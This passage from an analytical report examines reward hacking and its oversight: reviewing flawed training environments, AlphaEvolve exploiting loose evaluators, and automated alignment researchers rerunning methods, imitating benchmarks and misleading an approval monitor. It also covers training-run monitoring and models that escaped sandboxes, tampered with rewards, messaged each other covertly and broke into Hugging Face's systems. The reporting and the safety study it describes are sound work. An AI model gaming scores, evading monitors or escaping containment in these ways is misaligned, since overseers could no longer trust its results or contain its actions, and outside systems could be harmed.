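Of the changes that halve something, building half as many flawed environments helps most. Within the review, improving reviewers' decisions about flags helps slightly more than improving the monitor. Even a perfect monitor would leave 25 flawed environments if reviewers still dismissed a quarter of its true flags.

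If the two readers make mistakes independently, the second would have to check 110 dismissed flags to recover 15 flawed environments. Reworking every flagged environment removes the reviewers' mistakes altogether, but it means unnecessary work on 90 sound environments. That might be sensible for environments where a mistake could be dangerous, but wasteful for simple puzzles.

Reducing false alarms has no direct effect in the table, but it might make reviewers more careful. Of the 170 flags in the example, 53% are false, so a reviewer who dismisses a flag without much thought will be right more often than not. Making the monitor more sensitive could therefore let more flawed environments through. If it flagged 90 flawed environments but raised so many extra false alarms that reviewers dismissed more than a third of the true flags, more than 40 flawed environments would remain.

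Rapid growth can also produce more flags than reviewers can read. Suppose the developer now builds 2,000 environments with the same share of faults, but the reviewers can still handle only 170 flags. The monitor raises 340, so half go unread. If the unread environments enter training, 140 flawed ones get through, or 7% of the total instead of 4%. If the developer holds them back until someone has read the flags, 60 flawed ones get through and the developer temporarily can't use 170 environments. A freeze gives reviewers time to work through the backlog.

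The dismissal rate in this example is invented, but it seems plausible given OpenAI's second audit. If the engineers were right about all 249 tasks they judged broken, the agents and researcher who reviewed them wrongly cleared at least 49, or about 20%. The engineers may have been too strict, but OpenAI interprets the difference as a sign that the agents' review was conservative.

A developer can measure how often its own reviewers dismiss real faults by adding environments with known faults to the review queue. It would need a fair number of them, because if reviewers dismissed 5 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

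### Checking environments at the supplier

If preventing flawed environments helps most, the checks should start with the people who build them. OpenAI traces many of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro to the fact that its tasks came from real software projects, where people wrote problem descriptions for colleagues who could ask questions and wrote tests to confirm one particular change. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models. This would also suit training tasks, though purpose-built tasks cost more than ones collected automatically.

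A developer that buys environments also gets any mistakes the vendor made in them. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) propose to audit the environments that data vendors supply to Chinese AI developers. They run an AI safety community in China and want to place staff inside these companies to find and repair broken environments alongside the companies' own safety teams. They would also publish regular reports on the kinds of reward hacking they find.

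One vendor may sell the same environment to several developers, so a single repair could help them all. Outside auditors would also have less reason than a company's own staff to dismiss a flag that delays a training run. According to CMLKevin and Sun, employees at Chinese companies say that project leaders prefer to assign senior researchers to improving capabilities, and that many people there consider slower development too costly. Auditors inside those companies could face the same pressure.

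In the proposal, a short post from November 2026, CMLKevin and Sun claim that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 models leaked information through their records of code changes. They also estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and reducing harm. They don't explain how the leaks were counted or what qualified as a leak, and they are seeking funding for the audits, so both figures need a primary source. The leak figure should be easy to check because the environments are public. A program could search each environment's records for the reference solution, and a person could then read a sample of the matches to see whether they would have revealed the answer.

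## Letting a system search against a fixed score

After checking a score, a designer can keep it fixed and let a system search for anything that raises it. Game-playing programs were the first to work this way. Google DeepMind's Go programs, for example, improved by playing huge numbers of games against themselves and favouring the moves that led to wins. Outside games, people have to write the score themselves, and a thorough search tends to find their mistakes.

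### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent that searches for better algorithms. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, with one of the first results by a language model on open mathematical problems. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines using millions of samples from a language model, whereas AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with only thousands. By the time of Google DeepMind's follow-up, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), critical parts of Google's infrastructure were running algorithms that the agent had optimised.

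A search goes as follows:

1. A person describes the problem, supplies a simple starting program and writes an evaluator, which runs a program and gives it a score.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs so far and shows them to a language model, along with any advice from the person.
3. The language model rewrites parts of the code.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
5. The best of them join the pool for the next round.

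*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the selection step also keeps some variety in the pool, for example in program length. Without that variety, the search could settle too early on one approach.

The loop resembles Eureka's search over reward programs, but here the programs or their output are the final product. The language model's weights don't change, so if a program exploits the evaluator, people can delete it and no model will have learned the exploit.

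*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what such a search can do. It describes trying AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One problem is to find how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the answer is six, as anyone can check with coins.

The evaluator for this problem places a fixed number of balls of radius 1 against the central one. For each pair whose centres are a distance d less than 2 apart, it adds a penalty of 2 − d. Seven evenly spaced coins have neighbouring centres about 1.74 apart, giving a total penalty of about 1.85, while six coins have a penalty of 0. The penalty falls gradually as the coins separate, so the search can rank a near miss above a hopeless arrangement, which a pass-or-fail score wouldn't allow. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve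 found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous record.

Calls to a language model are slow, so Georgiev and colleagues usually asked the model for programs that search for a good arrangement instead of programs that output one directly. Each program had a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement found so far. One call to the model could then lead to millions of quick trials.

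### Results on 67 problems

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on several. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. On one of the simpler problems, the language-model calls needed to beat the published record cost a few dollars. The table shows some of the successes and failures.

| Problem | Best known result | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
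| Balls touching a central ball in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes (lower is better) | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Constant for sets whose differences cover every whole number up to n (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390, after people supplied code for a known method |
| Exponent comparing sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1447 | 1.1584; mathematicians later reached 1.1731 |
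| Longest list of +1s and −1s in which the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on never add up to more than 2 or less than −2 | 1,160 | 200, or 380 with a hint |

Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve best at combining standard ideas in ways nobody had yet spent the time to try. It was less useful where progress needed a new insight, or where the score didn't change gradually as the solution changed. It found no counterexamples to several famous conjectures, but this is only weak evidence that they are true, since the search could have missed one.

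People still influenced the search through their advice. AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In one case, the mathematicians told it only that a construction of a certain size was possible. It then found constructions of that size, which it hadn't managed without the hint.

### When the evaluator is loose

The first problem the mathematicians tried involved finding a function with certain properties. They let AlphaEvolve suggest any function and scored it by numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve from its values at sample points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score.

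For example, between 0 and 1, cos(20πx) equals 1 at every multiple of 0.1 and −1 halfway between them, so the signed area under the curve is 0. An evaluator that samples only the multiples of 0.1 would estimate the area as 1 and report that the function is never negative.

One remedy is to restrict what the system can submit. On related problems, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only step functions with steps of a fixed width. Such a function is constant within each step, so one sample per step gives the exact area. With this restriction, AlphaEvolve improved several published bounds, and the mathematicians would also use it if they returned to the first problem.

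For some problems, they also wrote a fast evaluator that rounds numbers and a slower, more reliable one that uses exact fractions. For others, they sampled a modest number of points during the search and checked the finished result at more points.

If a loose evaluator decides which programs survive, most of the run may go into refining an exploit, even if a check at the end keeps that exploit out of the published result. Applying the strict evaluator to every apparent record before the search builds on it would limit this, and should take little extra compute because records are rare.

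An unexpected score can also reveal a human mistake. The mathematicians believed they knew exactly when an inequality about polynomials held, and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding a counterexample in every other case, but it couldn't find one in some of them. When the mathematicians examined its polynomials, they realised they had overlooked the condition that the roots must add up to zero. Part of their reasoning relied on roots with equal absolute values, but, for example, five nonzero real numbers with equal absolute values can't add up to zero. They proposed two corrected inequalities, and another mathematician has since proved both.

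Even an accurate score may measure something slightly different from what people care about. Another problem concerned how certain sets behave as they grow without limit, but an evaluator can test only finite sets. At the sizes tested, AlphaEvolve slightly beat the best known growth rate. The mathematicians studied its method and concluded that the advantage arose because the sets were fairly small, and would become negligible as the sets grew.

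### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on training language models to behave better, which is harder to score than a mathematical construction. The experiment covered ten kinds of bad behaviour. In an earlier experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

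In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose widely studied failures that a deployed model might plausibly show, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each failure, they selected three to five public benchmarks as the target and hid another from the agents. They chose small open models that had room to improve on every benchmark.

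The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, searched for training methods and data. Five worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method and described it in a short paper. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result.

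The score for one benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 60% of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 60% of the gap on all three scores 60%, while one that closes 90% on two and nothing on the third scores 0, although its ordinary average is also 60%.

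The geometric mean was one of several precautions against easy ways to score well.

| Easy way to raise the score | Precaution |
|---|---|
| Improve one benchmark and ignore the rest | Geometric mean |
| Improve behaviour by damaging other abilities | Tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions |
| Train on the test questions | Agents never see them, and a monitor reads the code |
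| Copy the behaviour of a stronger model | The rules forbid it, and the monitor checks |
| Invent an explanation after seeing the result | Agents write the paper before training |

These precautions have limits. The mathematics test, for example, has 200 questions, so if a model gets 60% of them right, the margin of error is nearly 7 percentage points either way. A method could therefore lower the model's accuracy by 5 points and still pass.

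The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements persisted when the researchers tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also did better in almost every comparison using Petri, an automated audit that puts a model in scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour.

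When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. This supports using several different measures, as Shi and Knox recommended for reward rules. But all of these tests are proxies for behaviour in real use, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the winning method was about 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. This comparison favours the agent because it covers only the ten failures in the study. The agent was also optimising its Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

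### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method, which the project team then implemented and scored the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours of searching.

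Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost roughly $128, at about $4 an hour each, not counting graphics processors. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, so eight hours cost $1,200.

Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison because the human researchers couldn't test their ideas and revise them. The agents also tried about 150 methods per failure, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose every method really closes 50% of the gap, but each score has random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of six scores would be about 56% on average, and the best of 150 about 63%.

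The published figures can also make the difference look larger than it was. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the humans' figure averages all six of their ideas. The best agent method performed only 20% better than the best human idea.

In another test, 30 runs started from a human idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Both had read the same survey of published research, so they already had much of what the experts knew. The mathematicians found that expert advice helped AlphaEvolve a lot, but their hints often contained facts it hadn't been given.

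### Attempts to game the measures

After the runs, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for cheating in the records of 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. It confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. None involved a method that the researchers reported as the best for a given failure.

In 26 of the cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case chance gave it a higher score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved methods. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating.

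Only one of the cheating attempts reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Rescoring the leading methods on new questions would remove most of the benefit of reruns.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this was most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its reasoning. Future models may not do so. Chen, Wen and Kirchner add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring itself.

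### Who chooses the questions

In both projects, people chose nearly all the questions. At least one problem, about sets whose differences cover every whole number, was a partial exception because a literature search using Google's Gemini 2.5 model suggested it.

Figures from AI developers suggest that systems are taking over more of the research that follows. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

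Anthropic reported the same month that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Both companies reported on their own work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of it. Neither headline figure separates environment or reward design from other research, so neither shows how much of that design AI systems now lead.

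### The work that cheap search leaves to people

When search becomes easy, writing a good evaluator can take up a larger share of people's time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring that led to valid solutions. The mathematicians needed only a few hours for a typical problem, possibly because most of their problems came from the literature with a quantity to maximise or minimise already defined.

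Reading the results also takes time. In one family of problems, AlphaEvolve found new constructions in three, four and five dimensions, and another AI system, Deep Think, wrote proofs that they worked. A third system could formally verify a proof for three dimensions, but the higher-dimensional cases were too difficult for it, so the mathematicians checked those proofs by hand.

The automated alignment researchers produced far more methods than people could rerun, which is one reason each method came with a short paper. At 15 minutes each, reading all 1,601 papers would take one person about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. People could instead read only the leading papers, but they would then rely on the score to choose what they read.

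This evidence comes mainly from people describing their own projects, not from records of how researchers' time changed, but it suggests that the work left for people depends on how well they can already measure what they want. They can hand over most of the search within a day if they have a good measure, but without one the agents have nothing to optimise.

Some alignment failures have no benchmark because they are rare or new. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest training a model to predict such failures and building a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a full evaluation. People would then hand over part of the measuring too. They could check the new evaluation by holding back some real examples of the failure and testing whether it detects them.

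## Watching a training run and deciding when to stop it

Unlike an AlphaEvolve search, a training run changes the model's weights, so an exploit that earns reward becomes a habit, and further training can strengthen it. Checks before training catch many, but not all, of the environments that teach such habits. Developers therefore watch the run, and somebody has to decide whether to stop it because of what they see.

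Stopping a run is technically easy because the training software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and a developer can resume from any of them. Going back to a checkpoint means losing the time and computing spent since it was saved, plus the time needed to find and fix the cause of the problem.

### What developers can watch

The average score is the easiest thing to watch, but it is a poor way to detect cheating because it rises whether the model is learning to fix the shop's delivery charge or to write an exception for the test. A sudden jump on tasks the model had rarely solved is worth investigating, although real progress can also cause one.

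Reading a model's attempts shows how it got its score, but a reviewer who reads only a small sample can easily miss a change. Suppose a kind of cheating rises from 1% of attempts to 4%. The reviewer reads 100 attempts a day and raises an alarm if at least four of them show this cheating. This rule gives a false alarm on about 2% of days before the rise and misses the problem on 43% of days after it.

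Tracking how common a behaviour is over a run also helps to locate its cause, because a behaviour that the environments reward should become more common during training. Anthropic looked for a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the model continue its task. It found examples in training transcripts but no increase over the runs, and concluded that its environments probably weren't rewarding the tendency directly.

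Automated monitors can read far more than people can. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored. Mechanize estimates that developers spend $2,400 on computing per task. If all of that went on producing attempts, monitoring would add about $480.

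Review has to happen in stages because there are so many attempts. When Anthropic searched about 481 million past transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, a first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. If one transcript in 10,000 had raised a false alarm for people to check, they would have had about 48,100 to read.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on records of three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during outside evaluations. The monitors that review transcripts afterwards missed the case that worried Anthropic most. In that case, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught such behaviour.

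If developers feed a monitor's verdict back into the reward, training can favour cheats that the monitor can't detect. Suppose five of eight attempts pass the shop's tests, two honestly and three by cheating, and the monitor catches two of the cheats. If those two now score 0, the average falls to 0.375, and the missed cheat gets +0.625, the same as an honest repair. Anthropic says it modified the classifier in its riskier training environments to avoid encouraging evasion. A developer could instead use the verdict only to decide when to repair an environment or stop the run, but the detected cheats would then keep earning the full reward until somebody acted.

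Developers can also test a checkpoint on tasks from outside the training set. OpenAI built one such test after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The company took the hardest tasks from a security evaluation and added surrounding systems as bait, which the model was supposed to leave alone. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of tests when it ran without its production safeguards, and the newer Astra never did.

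A test like this covers a failure that has already happened. Anthropic's own pre-release tests had not shown how its models would behave in the outside evaluations. None of those tests had combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

### The February rollback

In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model wrote these notes even on tasks that didn't. It was also adding many caveats to its answers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty.

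Neither habit sounds very harmful, but the notes were worrying because the model had carried a trick from environments where it made sense to others where it didn't. It may have been learning to please whoever graded it, which would affect much more than code comments.

Anthropic went back three days, to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments before resuming training. In the old environments, the model would have learned the habits again from the same rewards, and without the earlier checkpoint it might have kept them even after the environments changed.

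This was a fairly easy case because the signs were visible in ordinary text and Anthropic caught them early enough to lose only three days. Anthropic had noticed reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 only late in training, when going back far enough to undo it could have meant discarding much of the run.

### Does cheating in training lead to anything worse?

A developer could tolerate some cheating and finish the run. Whether this is reasonable depends on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat.

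In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research reported an experiment on a pretrained model, which had learned from text but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They taught it about reward-hacking strategies, through either its prompt or specially written training documents, and then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with malicious people and faked agreement with its trainers' aims. As a coding agent, it attempted sabotage, including in the code for the study itself. Standard safety training with chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent.

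The researchers had given this model a head start by telling it about the hacks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute followed up the study outside Anthropic's production environments and found some of the same effect. OpenAI researchers ran some of the November study's tests on a model from one of their own training runs and found no such misalignment. But successful reward hacking was rare in that run, so the model may have had little to generalise from.

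Anthropic's August 2026 experiment was closer to ordinary training. Its researchers trained a model in the class of Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, on 80 real environments. Monitors had caught a model cheating in some of these environments during a real run, and a quality review had found that cheating was possible in the rest.

The resulting model hacked often and strongly pursued high scores. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox (the isolated computer it was supposed to stay on) and attacked simulated company and third-party systems to get the answers. It would tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. It also tried repeatedly to get round safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Before this training, the same model never launched an unauthorised attack in the security tests. None of the released models that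 Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree.

When there was no clear grader, or no reward to gain from misbehaving, the model appeared aligned. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task.

This effect is narrower than the one in the November study. The experiments differed in the starting model, the environments and how the model learned about the hacks, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. But the narrower effect may be harder to catch, because a model like this would pass many ordinary alignment tests. A developer who tests a checkpoint should include tasks with a visible grader and an easy way to cheat.

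In the August experiment's tests, another language model simulated the result of every action, and a model might behave differently on real systems. Anthropic also chose all 80 environments because a model could cheat in them, whereas an ordinary training mix isn't chosen that way. The result is therefore good evidence about heavy reward hacking, but it doesn't show how much reward hacking a developer could safely ignore. Anthropic considers reward hacking a plausible contributor to that summer's security incidents, though not the only cause.

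Anthropic also found evidence that adding environments for alignment training can substantially reduce both the hacking and the reward-seeking. A developer who discovers hacking late can therefore try this instead of discarding the run. I would still prefer to return to an earlier checkpoint if it is recent, since a substantial reduction can leave some of the behaviour in place.

### The signs before the Hugging Face incident

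The attack on Hugging Face happened during security evaluations, but similar behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's training runs two months earlier. The dates here come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training can't reach the files a task needs, and tries to get past the internet block | None reported |
| 12–13 May | Agents that should be working separately start leaving one another messages | None reported |
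| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the messages, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July outage don't know how significant the messages are |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to an evaluation | On-call staff advise that stopping the evaluation isn't required |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down a shared service | OpenAI takes the service offline, makes repairs and resumes evaluations on 7 July |
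| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI doesn't yet know |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads to an investigation | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation runs and connects them with the break-in |

Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, which drew on a conference talk by OpenAI researchers, suggested that staff noticed nothing for more than a month. The later technical report is more troubling in one respect, because it shows that a team had seen the behaviour about six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

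*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports warning signs in a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident. When OpenAI ran its latest monitors over that run, they showed the model increasingly searching for hidden files or evaluation code and probing the limits of its tools. Training reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the trend might have been less clear at the time.

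Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the reasoning in many of its main training runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That might have been enough warning, but the alert on 27 June had already given staff two weeks, so better monitoring would have helped only if people had also responded differently.

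OpenAI could have found another clue in the evaluation scores. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working. A developer could keep a list of tasks that no model has solved and watch attempts at them most closely.

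On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody thought it had to stop. OpenAI has since changed the default response to its most serious alerts. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

The new default makes sense even if most alerts are false. Suppose each pause to investigate takes two hours, while ignoring a real alert eventually loses the developer two weeks, or 336 hours. Pausing then saves time on average if more than about one alert in 168 is real. The threshold would be lower if the calculation included harm to a company like Hugging Face as well as the developer's own time.

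### What stopped, and what allowed it to restart

After the summer's incidents, both companies paused part of their training.

| What paused | Why | What came before it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during outside evaluations | A new live monitor; some environments stayed paused for manual review or a better monitor |
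| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run, until 28 August | The same | Smaller runs to test behaviour and safeguards, then new safety and security requirements |
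| OpenAI's training of its most capable models, for 11 days until 1 October | A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access | Attempts by other agents to break out, followed by repairs |

In February, Anthropic acted on something it saw in the run itself, whereas these later pauses all followed a model reaching systems it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic began looking for its own incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one, and it later found another that dated from January. The company said in Axios's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that it used the time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes.

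Some training continued during every pause. While OpenAI held back its largest run, it continued smaller ones under stricter controls, partly to gather evidence about whether the largest would be safe. This was a sensible use of the delay, although small runs may not reveal behaviour that appears only after much more training.

OpenAI acted faster in September than it had in the spring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it contained the incident and used the pause to strengthen its defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the result as an "offline world". Teams of agents tried to break out of it, found previously unknown flaws and gave OpenAI a list of repairs to make before training resumed.

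The evidence for resuming was still limited. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that its testers hadn't found an easy way for agents to get online and hide their activity from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to use or easy to detect. In a separate pilot review, METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research had found a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

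A developer can also finish a run and then decline to release the model. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. This decision was separate from the September pause. OpenAI hopes to run further reinforcement learning on the same base model, keeping the earlier training and redoing the later part. That costs much more than going back three days, but a developer can still do it when tests give a clear result only at the end of a run.

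The developers made all these decisions themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI didn't say in its announcements who ordered the summer pauses. In June, on-call staff advised that an evaluation could continue. The company has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

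### Making the case before the run continues

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation to justify continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, so that the decision would no longer depend on somebody noticing a reason to stop. The company would like this documentation eventually to become a safety case.

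*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to training. It calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists OpenAI's main guidelines. Developers should use agents and people to clean up training data, and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit an environment. They should hide the model's reasoning from automated graders, track how often the model recognises that it is in a test, and set limits on that rate that block further progress. They should also use checkpoints from the run to attack its own sandbox, keep records that nobody can alter,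 and have serious alerts pause the run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model.

A developer who lists precautions still has to show that they are sufficient. For the shop's coding agent, the developer might claim that no more than 0.5% of attempts involve cheating, so the run can continue for another week. Suppose the monitor correctly flags 0.2% of attempts as cheating. If it catches 80% of the cheats that staff plant to test it, the true rate is about 0.25% and the claim holds. If it catches only 10%, the true rate is about 2% and the claim fails. A good safety case would include the catch rate and explain why the planted cheats resemble the ones a model would invent.

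Developers also have to revise the argument during training, because a model changes with every update, while an aircraft design stays much the same between reviews. Evidence from Monday's checkpoint may not apply to Friday's, especially if the model has learned a new way to cheat in between. A developer would have to repeat the tests during the run and decide in advance which results would stop it. Otherwise staff could always find a reason to let an expensive run continue, as reviewers did when they dismissed correct flags on Anthropic's environments.

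By November, OpenAI was using a version of this process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and relies more on containment and monitoring during training because it is less certain at that stage that a model is aligned. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions, with oversight from the board committee, so the group's review appears to be optional.

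## Who answers for what the system learned

OpenAI wants safety cases to justify a training run before it continues. If the run still produces a model that does harm, somebody has to explain what happened, fix the problem and perhaps pay for the damage. People usually also want to know who was at fault, which is hard to say when nobody told the model to behave that way.

### The responsibility gap

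In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that sometimes nobody is at fault. He starts from the ordinary idea that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. The maker of a machine passes control to its user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. For example, the user is responsible if a candle burns down a house during normal use, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

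A machine that keeps learning no longer behaves as its manual describes. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that uses reinforcement learning to adapt to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the firm a lot of money. The maker can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery, so nobody could have predicted or prevented the delay. Even a proof that the lift will eventually reach the best average waiting time doesn't help, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors on the way.

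Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. In his view, blaming the maker despite that gap would be unjust.

The argument fits language models less well than lifts because it depends heavily on the lift learning while it carries passengers. Developers usually stop changing a language model's weights before release, so they can test the finished policy and return to an earlier checkpoint if they dislike it. But they can't work out the policy by inspecting billions of weights, and some agents have reached real systems during training.

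Matthias also describes designers as losing control by degrees. A designer who trains a neural network still chooses its structure, but one who lets an evolutionary search write the program gives up even that choice, because a layer of machine-written code lies between the designer and the product. A language model that writes reward code or training environments adds a similar layer.

### Tracking and tracing

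In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that people can stay responsible for a highly autonomous system if it meets two conditions. They developed the conditions for weapons but meant them to apply more widely.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Testing this means asking what the system would do if the facts were different. In one example, an image classifier seems to distinguish wolves from huskies, but it has learned to look for snow in the background. It labels its usual photographs correctly but would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

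The coding agent that returns £24 for a parcel of exactly 30 kilograms fails in the same way. A designer can check the condition by changing a fact that matters, such as the parcel's weight, and seeing whether the charge changes correctly. The designer can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the test file, and see whether the agent's repair stays the same.

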